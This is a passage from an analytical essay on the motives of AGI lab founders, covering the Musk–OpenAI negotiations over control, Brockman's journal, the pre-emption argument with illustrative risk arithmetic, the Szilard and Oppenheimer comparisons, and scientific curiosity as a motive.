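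By the summer of 2017 they agreed that AGI would cost far more than donors would give. In August, Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his go-between with OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever could accept his control at the start. But their "non-negotiable" was a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of an AGI, with power spread more widely after two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

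They went on negotiating. A table from September, drawn up by Brockman and Sutskever, proposed giving Musk 51.2% of the company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, so the two were willing to let Musk own most of it. Board votes were harder to agree on. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the others, while Musk wanted the right to fill four. If nobody else sat on the board, three votes out of six would let Musk block any decision, and four out of seven would let him win every vote. Musk wrote that his control would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members.

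Brockman and Sutskever did not trust this assurance. In a joint email they told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he had said he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They argued that since all of them feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", it made no sense to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator. In the same email they asked Altman why he wanted the chief executive's title so badly and complained that his reasons kept changing.

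Musk replied on 20 September that this was "the final straw". He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

The emails support part of Hao's account, since they show clearly that Altman wanted the top job. They offer no direct evidence of the private appeal to Brockman. Brockman and Sutskever were already insisting on limits to Musk's power in August, so the appeal may have mattered less than she suggests. Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit should also be treated with some caution, because he told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large philanthropic fund, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more money if OpenAI dropped it.

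Musk's testimony fits the documents less well. He said under oath before the trial that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" and stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million. But Birchall had already held back a payment in late August, with Musk's agreement, while Musk was negotiating for a majority of the planned company. In September Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya". "B Corp" was the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Someone filed the papers for one in OpenAI's name on 15 September.

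Musk may well have felt tricked later that autumn, but withholding the August payment looks at least as much like bargaining as suspicion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reports that his three days of testimony cast some doubt on his simple story of betrayal. He had also overstated his donations, posting in 2023 that he had given about $100 million, more than twice what the court found he had given.

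OpenAI says the talks collapsed because the others would not give Musk full control, and the documents largely support this. Brockman testified that nobody should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI", as quoted in *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. He and Sutskever had put that principle to Musk in writing more than eight years earlier, so he did not adopt it for the jury's benefit.

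Other parts of OpenAI's version have weaker support. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to one of Musk's court filings, claims that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. The post quotes no document from the time for either claim, so both depend on the accounts of people he was suing.

The second quarrel led to Musk's exit. In January 2018, by OpenAI's account, he backed and then rejected a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new digital currency. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that only Tesla offered even a hope of competing. When they did not accept the proposal, he resigned on 20 February.

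The public explanation cited a real conflict with Tesla but left out that Musk was actively pursuing it. In texts from about that time, Zilis asked Musk whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He told her to remain "close and friendly", and added that Tesla would try to recruit three or four OpenAI people.

Musk probably did believe that OpenAI would fail. He gave the same reason in November 2018 to Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve, who had no stake in the quarrel. We can't use the papers to separate that belief from his failure to win control, since he may have thought OpenAI was doomed partly because he wasn't running it. The founders were deciding who should own AGI, and the papers don't show anyone in these negotiations proposing that the group give up on it.

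### Brockman's journal

Brockman's notes are the most revealing documents in the case, and the ones whose meaning the two sides dispute most. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the "only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In an email to Musk that same month, he and Sutskever said they were "happy to give up on the equity" if it meant working with him.

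The entry is good evidence for the interest explanation, because Brockman named money as a consideration where he had nothing to gain by mentioning it. But it was one of two considerations, and the other matches what he was telling Musk about control. By then Brockman had been working at the nonprofit for nearly two years, so the entry helps explain which kind of company he wanted, but not why he had set out to build AGI.

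OpenAI did not address the $1 billion line in its January reply. At trial Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked him why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The size of the stake makes it harder to dismiss the question in his journal as a daydream, though it is not evidence of what he wanted in 2017.

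OpenAI mainly complained that Musk's lawyers had taken other passages out of context. It published longer extracts from a September call with Musk and from notes dated 6 November 2017. Readers can partly check the complaint against these extracts, but OpenAI selected them itself and cut part of the text.

| What Musk's side quoted | What the longer notes add | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
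| Musk wanted OpenAI to remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor" | Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to a B-corp or ordinary company with a philanthropic character | Large: he was planning a for-profit himself |
| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | Sutskever had just said that he could be happy in a nonprofit, and a later list ranks a well-funded nonprofit second | Moderate: a preference, with an acceptable alternative |
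| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Brockman next drafted a statement that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went | Large: he may have been explaining why they should not make a promise |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Brockman had just recorded Musk's support for their attempt to raise money | Small: he was already rejecting the idea |

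Context matters most for the line about a lie. In October, by OpenAI's account, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit, which meant giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and promising not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. OpenAI says the two men did not accept because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then set up a for-profit without his approval. The draft statement in the notes fits this reading well.

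Brockman also predicted that Musk would accuse them of dishonesty, and would be right to, because they still wanted the for-profit, "just without him". OpenAI answers that Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a B-corp, and that nobody told him they had accepted terms when they hadn't. Neither answer fully addresses Brockman's point, because Musk could have known that they wanted a for-profit with him and still not known that they wanted one without him.

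Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026). The messages that the judge collected are narrowly consistent with his testimony, because they express a wish and a promise to try rather than a commitment. In September 2017 Brockman wrote to Zilis that he would "like to continue" with the nonprofit structure, and in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. But a donor could easily have taken these statements for a commitment, and Brockman's private notes suggest that he saw that danger.

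Brockman wrote the line about stealing the nonprofit while he and Sutskever were considering whether to remove Musk from the board. He added that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also noted Sutskever's feeling that they should not kick Musk out and should try to make the nonprofit work. They left Musk on the board. But a few days later, in notes titled "our plan", Brockman wrote about how nice "making the billions" would be and recorded that they had been considering a switch to a for-profit.

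OpenAI created its profit-making arm in March 2019, a year after Musk resigned. Readers who think Musk released the others from any duty by resigning and not objecting to Altman's draft terms will see no theft. Others may side with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who reacted to Altman's commercial plans in March 2018 by wondering whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following year. Scott was writing to colleagues six years before any lawsuit, so his remark is useful evidence of how the plans looked from outside.

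Brockman had to read parts of the journal aloud in court. Belanger reports in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies in Musk lawsuit* that he called the experience "very painful" but said he was not ashamed of any of it. His explanations are worth considering because only he knows what he meant by his shorthand. But he gave them with his reputation and a great deal of money at stake, so they are most credible where the surrounding notes support them.

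### Ranking the sources on motive

From strongest to weakest, the sources can prove roughly the following about why someone acted:

1. Private notes, read whole, are the best evidence of what a person was weighing on a particular day. Brockman's notes prove that he was thinking about wealth, but not that wealth decided the matter.
2. Messages between allies, such as those between Musk and Zilis, are nearly as good, because the writers had less need to pretend. They usually reveal tactics more clearly than reasons.
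3. Messages to opponents, partners and donors prove what the writer offered and wanted the reader to believe.
4. Sworn testimony comes late and from people with a stake in the result, but opposing lawyers can test it against the papers. It is most convincing when it hurts the witness, as Musk's admission that he had suspected a swindle in 2017 hurt his argument about timing.
5. Later interviews have the same problems with memory and no oath. They can, however, cover what a lawsuit leaves out, including how seriously the founders took the risk of extinction.
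6. Press statements and lawyers' filings prove little beyond the case that each side wants to make, apart from the documents they quote.

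## The explanation from pre-emption: careful people should build it first

The first email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains most of the pre-emption argument. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned through a nonprofit, whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

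Altman's email to Musk alone is weak evidence of what he believed, because he was courting a likely donor. But he had already given the same warning on his blog that February, so he did not invent the fear for Musk's benefit. The email also shows that he was arguing for pre-emption before OpenAI had a name, staff or money, which rules out the cynical account that the founders thought of the argument afterwards to excuse what they had built.

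### Five premises

Altman left some steps out. The full argument needs five premises, and its holders have put the first four in their own words.

1. Other people will build AGI if we don't. Altman thought this nearly certain.
2. It matters who builds it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".
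3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise win. Altman's plan of June 2015 made safety "a first-class requirement". Fortune (2026) describes the theory at Anthropic as being that no rival company will act as responsibly.
4. We have a fair chance of winning. Altman thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers.
5. By joining the race, we would not add more danger than our care removes.

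For anyone who accepts all five, staying out is no longer the cautious choice, because a careful researcher who refuses to build leaves the work to someone worse and everyone else bears the extra risk. The argument does not require AI to be safe. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25%, according to The Information, but he can run a lab without contradiction if he thinks the chance would be higher without it. Anthropic makes the same case in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, calling its position a calculated bet.

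### DeepMind's first backers

DeepMind's founders thought of themselves as careful before they had competitors to race. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who wrote about the technology's dangers, introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times reconstruction by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that the founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely placed to protect the world. Suleyman saw no contradiction in building a technology they thought dangerous, and said the goal was to mitigate the downsides rather than to pause development.

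Few people were interested in AGI in 2010, so the founders could hardly claim that a careless rival was about to build it first. The pre-emption argument explains why they were confident that they were the right people to build it, but not why they decided to start. Thiel's motives are harder to establish. He had been giving money to Yudkowsky's institute for years and so had heard the warnings, but that doesn't show that the warnings led him to invest.

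Musk's reason for investing in DeepMind is clearer, though Musk himself is the main source for it. In about 2012, Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing", according to Walter Isaacson's *The control key* (TIME, 2023). When Google wanted to buy the company, Musk told Hassabis that Google's co-founder Larry Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway, and Musk lost his means of monitoring the lab.

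Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies began bidding heavily for researchers. But as Metz and colleagues report, he and his co-founders demanded a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept these conditions, so they chose Google. Their willingness to take less money is fairly good evidence that safety mattered to them.

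### Musk, Page and Google

Musk had been close friends with Page and often stayed at his house. At a birthday party for Musk in Napa Valley, they argued over whether AI would destroy humanity, and Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the jury in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of that insult, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

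The dates are a reason not to take him literally. Isaacson's biography places the party in 2013, according to *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023). Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place it in July 2015, and *AI Valley* (Rivlin, 2025) also dates the quarrel to that summer. If the party was in July 2015, Altman had already proposed the lab, and Musk had replied "Agree on all" to a detailed plan on 24 June. If it was in 2013, nearly two years passed between the insult and the proposal. Musk already feared Google, though the quarrel may well have hardened that fear.

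Accounts also differ on what Page said. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as testifying that Page thought it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as the AI survived. Metz and colleagues report that Page predicted humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Page's acceptance of human extinction would be a stronger reason to start a rival lab than his optimism about merging with machines.

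OpenAI's lawyers disputed how much AI safety had mattered to Musk, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*. Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from people trying to make money on it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). But xAI dates from 2023, so it is poor evidence of what he thought eight years earlier. In a private email to Altman in November 2015, he wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". The email is among the trial exhibits listed in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

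The founders' plans for being more careful than Google were mostly about who would make decisions. In June Altman suggested that five people, including himself and Musk, should rule on difficult uses of the technology. In October he proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. In a November email that OpenAI later published, he promised Musk bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. These rules would have governed the release of a finished system, but they offered no protection against a system that became dangerous during training and no method for making one safe.

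An outsider soon questioned the fifth premise. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released copy, warned Musk that OpenAI's approach of open-sourcing AI might "increase the risk to the world". Sutskever replied to the group that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing the science was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup." In this exchange they addressed the danger of publishing, but not whether a new competitor would make Google hurry.

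### Szilard and the bomb

Amodei has said that he identifies with Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Roose told CBS News that Amodei's combination of fear and ambition comes directly from Szilard's story. Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies of the standard history of the bomb, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), and invited Rhodes to speak. Rhodes told The Information that he was struck by the moral panic over AI, which he said comes with every new technology.

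Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, he asked physicists in America and France to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. That summer Szilard helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and he later worked on the Manhattan Project in Chicago.

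The comparison holds on several points. Szilard saw the danger before most people, he could not keep the science secret, and he had no reliable way of finding out how far Germany had got. Germany made no serious effort to build a bomb after 1942, but nobody in America could have known that in 1939. Trying to build something first can be a reasonable bet even if it turns out that no rival was seriously trying to build it.

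The comparison with Szilard holds less well on restraint. Szilard tried secrecy first and turned to building when it failed. Amodei worried about secrecy too, and wrote early OpenAI memos on computers with no internet connection. But he was also among the researchers who published the scaling measurements of 2020, which showed every competitor how much a model would improve with more computing power. Altman planned to build first and seek restraint later. In June 2015 he told Musk that they should hold back a letter calling for regulation until the lab was under way.

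The two technologies are also dangerous in different ways. A nuclear bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so in 1939 the danger depended almost entirely on who would have it. AI resembles the bomb if the fear is that a dictator will misuse it. But if the fear is that people will lose control of the system, a careful builder faces much the same technical problem as a careless one, and building it first doesn't solve that problem.

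The comparison is weakest after Germany's defeat. Szilard had wanted the bomb because Hitler might get one, and by the spring of 1945 that reason was gone. In May he tried to persuade James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, that using the weapon could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. In July he drafted a petition to President Truman, arguing that the German danger was over and that America should not drop atomic bombs on Japan unless it had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. About 70 scientists on the project signed the petition, but it did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. Szilard spent much of the rest of his life working for arms control.

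So Szilard's case for building had an end date, and he changed his position when it came. By then he could not stop the project, because the government owned it and could continue without him. Amodei runs his company and could do more, but he also owns a stake in it. And no surrender will mark the end of his race, since a lab that overtakes one careless rival can always point to another, at home or in China.

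### The argument as arithmetic

A little algebra makes it clearer how much the argument depends on each premise. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe if a careless lab leads, and *p* the risk if a careful one does. Let *a* be the chance that the careful lab leads if it enters the race, and *s* the risk that its entry adds by speeding everyone up.

Suppose first that someone is certain to build AGI. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is *q*. If it enters, the risk is $ap + (1-a)q + s$. Entry therefore lowers the risk only when

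$$a(q-p) > s.$$

If *q* is 20%, *p* is 10% and *a* is 30%, the gain from entry is 30% of 10 percentage points, or 3 points. The careful lab should then enter if doing so adds less than 3 points of risk by speeding up the race. The values of *q*, *p* and *a* are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Now suppose that without the careful lab, others would build AGI only with probability *r*. Staying out then leaves a risk of *rq* instead of *q*, and the condition becomes

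$$a(q-p) > s + (1-r)q.$$

If *r* is 90%, the extra term is 10% of 20%, or 2 points, which leaves a margin of only 1 point for *s*. Altman's "almost definitely" was therefore a much larger concession than it sounds. If *r* is below 85%, entry raises the risk in this example even if it doesn't speed anything up.

| Illustrative case | Gain from care | Cost of making AGI certain | Margin left for *s* |
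|---|---|---|---|
| Others certain to build it | 3 points | 0 | 3 points |
| Others 90% likely to build it | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 90% likely, and the careful lab has a 20% chance of leading | 2 points | 2 points | 0 |
| 90% likely, and care cuts the risk only to 15% | 1.5 points | 2 points | −0.5 points |
| Others 80% likely to build it | 3 points | 4 points | −1 point |

Founders have sometimes put *a* very low. When Musk urged OpenAI to join Tesla in early 2018, he conceded in an email quoted by Fortune that even with Tesla's help, OpenAI had only a slim chance of acting as a counterweight to Google. If he meant something like 5%, the gain from care in this example would be half a point. Five years later he said OpenAI might be ahead of Google, so he had been too pessimistic. But a founder has to decide whether to enter using the estimate available at the time.

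The argument for building it first makes the labs' case look stronger than it is, because taking the lead is not enough. A careful lab that finishes first protects nobody if a careless one finishes a month later and loses control of its system. The careful lab would need a lead long enough to solve the safety problem, or some way of stopping the others. Amodei told The New York Times in February 2026 that he expected some system might go wrong and hoped it would not be Anthropic's, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. If the failure killed everyone, it would not matter whose system it was.

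The formula also compares entering only with doing nothing, but a founder with money and influence could instead try to lower *r*. The AI researcher David Krueger made this case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca. He said that people at the labs want something to defuse the race but mostly don't believe that this can happen. He thinks they are mistaken, because the race depends on huge numbers of computer chips and the energy to run them, and governments could restrict access to both. *r* also depends on what rival developers were actually doing in 2015, but a founder who treats it as fixed has already assumed that efforts to lower it will fail.

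### Every careful lab was also a competitor

DeepMind's founders thought they were uniquely placed to protect the world. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Some OpenAI staff later left to found Anthropic, partly because they no longer trusted OpenAI to be careful. Musk started xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) wrote that by then Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligent system that would not do so.

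The main objection to the pre-emption argument comes from this history. Each group of founders portrayed an earlier group as careless, but the earlier group had also claimed to be the most careful, and they can't all have been right. People probably overestimate their own caution and underestimate their rivals', which makes the gap between *q* and *p* look wider than it is.

A later entrant also gains less, even if it is careful, because it may take the lead from another careful lab. If a third of its 30% chance of leading comes at the expense of an equally careful lab, the gain in the example falls from 3 points to 2, while the extra competition still adds risk.

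The early emails contain some evidence about *s*. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to its new staff. OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 the next day. Two months later Musk wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency" and warned that without the best people it would "get whipped by Deepmind". Musk later told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI had turned a "unipolar world", in which DeepMind controlled about three-quarters of AI talent, into a "bipolar" one. These messages show that OpenAI's arrival set off a bidding war for researchers, but not that DeepMind took more risks because of it, which is what *s* measures.

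The labs reply that a careful competitor can also make the field safer. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models. A lab at the frontier may also influence laws and set standards that its rivals have to match. CA23, a pseudonymous critic of the company, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

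This is a serious reply, because a careful lab's example can reduce risk even when the lab loses. Suppose it cuts the risk from a careless leader from 20% to 18%. The careless lab still leads 70% of the time, so the benefit is 70% of 2 percentage points, or 1.4 points, nearly half the original gain from winning. But the careful lab can also worsen its rivals' habits by releasing products that they feel they have to match.

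CA23 objects to the plan for winning. As CA23 describes it, Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, very little time for a problem that researchers have worked on for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, argues more broadly in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a lab can be the best available option and still be insufficient. In the illustrative case, a careful lab that enters and adds no risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 17%.

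### A researcher who stopped believing it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 because he no longer accepted this reasoning. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Mediafax's *„Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului* reports that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's emphasis on safety. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his description of Anthropic, which is close to the third premise: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

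Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they are under, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not claim that the work was fake. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He also said that labs were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

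This criticism weakens the pre-emption argument more than a charge of hypocrisy would. In the algebra, *p*, the risk when a careful lab leads, is fixed. If Coxon is right, *p* rises as competition intensifies, and each new entrant intensifies it. If *p* rose from 10% to 15% in the example, the gain from entry would halve, even before counting *s*. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but he similarly argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do along the way.

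Coxon's testimony is limited because he had been at Anthropic for only four months. The headline of a report by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, puts his time there at three years, but that figure covers both labs. His view of how Anthropic will behave under pressure is therefore mostly a forecast. But he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, when the company was already preparing to go public, so it is hard to find a financial motive for what he said.

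Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and builds its models with extensive safeguards. Two of its senior researchers went further. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Without such a plan, the lab's claim to a lower *p* depends mainly on its staff being more willing than their rivals to look for one, and to stop if they don't find it.

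Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, said in a personal capacity that developers keep building systems they think dangerous because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that they are racing less responsible developers. He still works at Anthropic, hoping his research will make extinction less likely. A serving employee had little to gain by citing commercial incentives, so his answer is good evidence that pre-emption is a real motive inside the lab, but not the only one.

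## The explanation from curiosity: scientists who wanted to see whether it could be done

The two reasons Marks gave, commercial incentives and the fear of worse rivals, fit a large company in 2026 better than they fit the people who began the work. In 2010 nobody was racing DeepMind, and there were easier ways to get rich than building AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever, had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, and for much of that time most of his field thought they were a dead end. Curiosity is the simplest explanation for why such people did the work.

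Mallaby puts this idea first in *The Infinity Machine*. A library catalogue lists his introduction as "The sweetness". According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, his answer is that a scientist who gets the chance to build something cannot resist, and the consequences come later.

Metz tells a similar story in *Genius Makers* but writes more about money. The opening, which Wired ran as an excerpt in 2021, describes an auction that Hinton held in December 2012 for a company he had formed with two students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky. The company had no products, only its three founders, who had just won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind all bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and sold to Google because he cared more about finding the right home for his research than about getting the highest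 price. He accepted his share of the money, so he wasn't indifferent to it, but it plainly wasn't his only motive.

### "Too sweet"

Hinton gave his own reason at a 2015 meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, according to the New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He told Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

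The remark is unusually good evidence of motive, because the reporter heard it in person and published it the same year, and because it did Hinton no credit. But Hinton had just said that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", when he would be 122. He was accepting a danger he thought lay far beyond his lifetime, which is easier than accepting one due in ten years.

The reporter was reminded of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer was answering a narrower question when he spoke the line that people usually quote as a confession about scientific curiosity in general. He was testifying in April 1954 at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. Officials held against him his advice in 1949, when a committee he chaired opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee doubted the design and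 had moral objections to so destructive a weapon. By early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better design, and most of the scientific opposition faded.

According to the hearing's transcript, Oppenheimer explained this change by saying, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb, and that he did not think anybody had opposed making it.

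So he was describing how a good design had overcome his objections to a weapon, and moments earlier he had said that the world would be somewhat safer if neither side had developed it. He also had a reason to stress the engineering, because the board was weighing whether his opposition showed disloyalty, and technical doubts were safer to admit than moral ones.

Joseph Rotblat is a better witness to curiosity at Los Alamos. He was a physicist who left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its attempt at a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity: they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Rotblat was writing forty years later, but he had no need to excuse them. His departure also shows that a physicist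 could feel the same curiosity and still leave.

### Einstein and Ender

Hassabis spoke at the same Royal Society meeting. He called DeepMind an "Apollo Program" to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". He talked of artificial scientists that could work on climate change, disease and poverty, problems perhaps too complex for even the cleverest people. On this view, AGI is a scientific instrument that would serve every science at once. That makes it very hard for a curious person to give up, because Hassabis thought he would lose the answers in every field, while a biologist who abandons a dangerous experiment loses only one.

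Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, quotes Demis Hassabis telling Mallaby that at two in the morning he feels "like reality is staring at me, screaming at me". Hassabis also said he would not have swapped his Nobel Prize for any amount of money.

According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis wants to surpass Newton and Einstein as a scientist, but he also identifies with Ender Wiggin from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985). Ender is a gifted boy whom military officers train, through war games on a space station, to save humanity from an alien species. Hassabis first read the novel around the time of his doctorate, according to a review on the blog Millicosm. Ender is an awkward hero for someone building a dangerous technology, because he believes his last battle is an exam and learns only afterwards that he has destroyed a real planet.

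A person can want to understand nature without minding who finds the answer, but Ender has to be the one who does it. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded centre to create safe superintelligence, a mix of Ender's space station and the Manhattan Project. The reviewer sees a tension between the two ambitions and complains that Mallaby never says whether one man can pursue both. The Digitopoly reviewer emphasises rivalry more, and sees all the leaders in the book as fiercely competitive people whose desire to win often takes over.

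The sale to Google shows how hard these motives are to separate. Metz and his New York Times colleagues attribute the refusal of Facebook's larger offer to the founders' safety conditions. The LessWrong reviewer, citing Mallaby, says Hassabis rejected Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The reviewer adds that Hassabis preferred Google to a bid from Musk mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. The same decision therefore supports either the pre-emption argument or the discovery explanation, depending on the account, and all the reasons may be true. Greed explains the decision least well, though Hassabis made $136 million from the sale, according to Knowles.

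Some reviewers think Mallaby trusts his subject too much. The Wire's reviewers find that his admiration "sometimes tips into advocacy". They contrast Hassabis's claim that he is not interested in power for its own sake with the book's report that he quietly pushed Suleyman out of the company. They add that Suleyman's own account of his departure differs sharply, and that Mallaby seems to have sided against him. Knowles complains that the book has "wholeheartedly swallowed" the idea that AI will change everything. That idea also affects how readers judge Hassabis's motives, because curiosity looks almost irresistible if he is close to unlocking the secrets of the universe, while ordinary ambition may be enough to explain him if he is making very good software.

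The best support for Hassabis's picture of himself is that he once lost the lead because of his scientific views. Mallaby recalls in his thirteenth chapter that DeepMind's founding business plan listed the idea that language is intelligence expressed among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Hassabis believed that a machine had to act in a world, real or simulated, to understand it. DeepMind underestimated scaling in about 2019 and fell behind, and a man who cared only about winning would probably have copied OpenAI sooner. But pride in his own theory would have delayed him in much the same way.

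Sutskever's curiosity showed in his enthusiasm for bigger networks and for AGI. Hinton has said that Sutskever, as his student, kept insisting that a bigger network would work better. Hinton thought this was a cop-out until it turned out to be largely right. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that Sutskever led colleagues at OpenAI in chants of "Feel the AGI". He also feared the result, and at a leadership retreat he burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong aims, but he remained enthusiastic. Mallaby writes that Sutskever loved OpenAI partly because it revered engineers, while Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed its work as brute force.

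Hassabis wanted to find out how intelligence works, and a result short of AGI might have satisfied him. Sutskever was already fairly sure that scale would produce AGI, so all that remained for him was to build it.

### Seoul, March 2016

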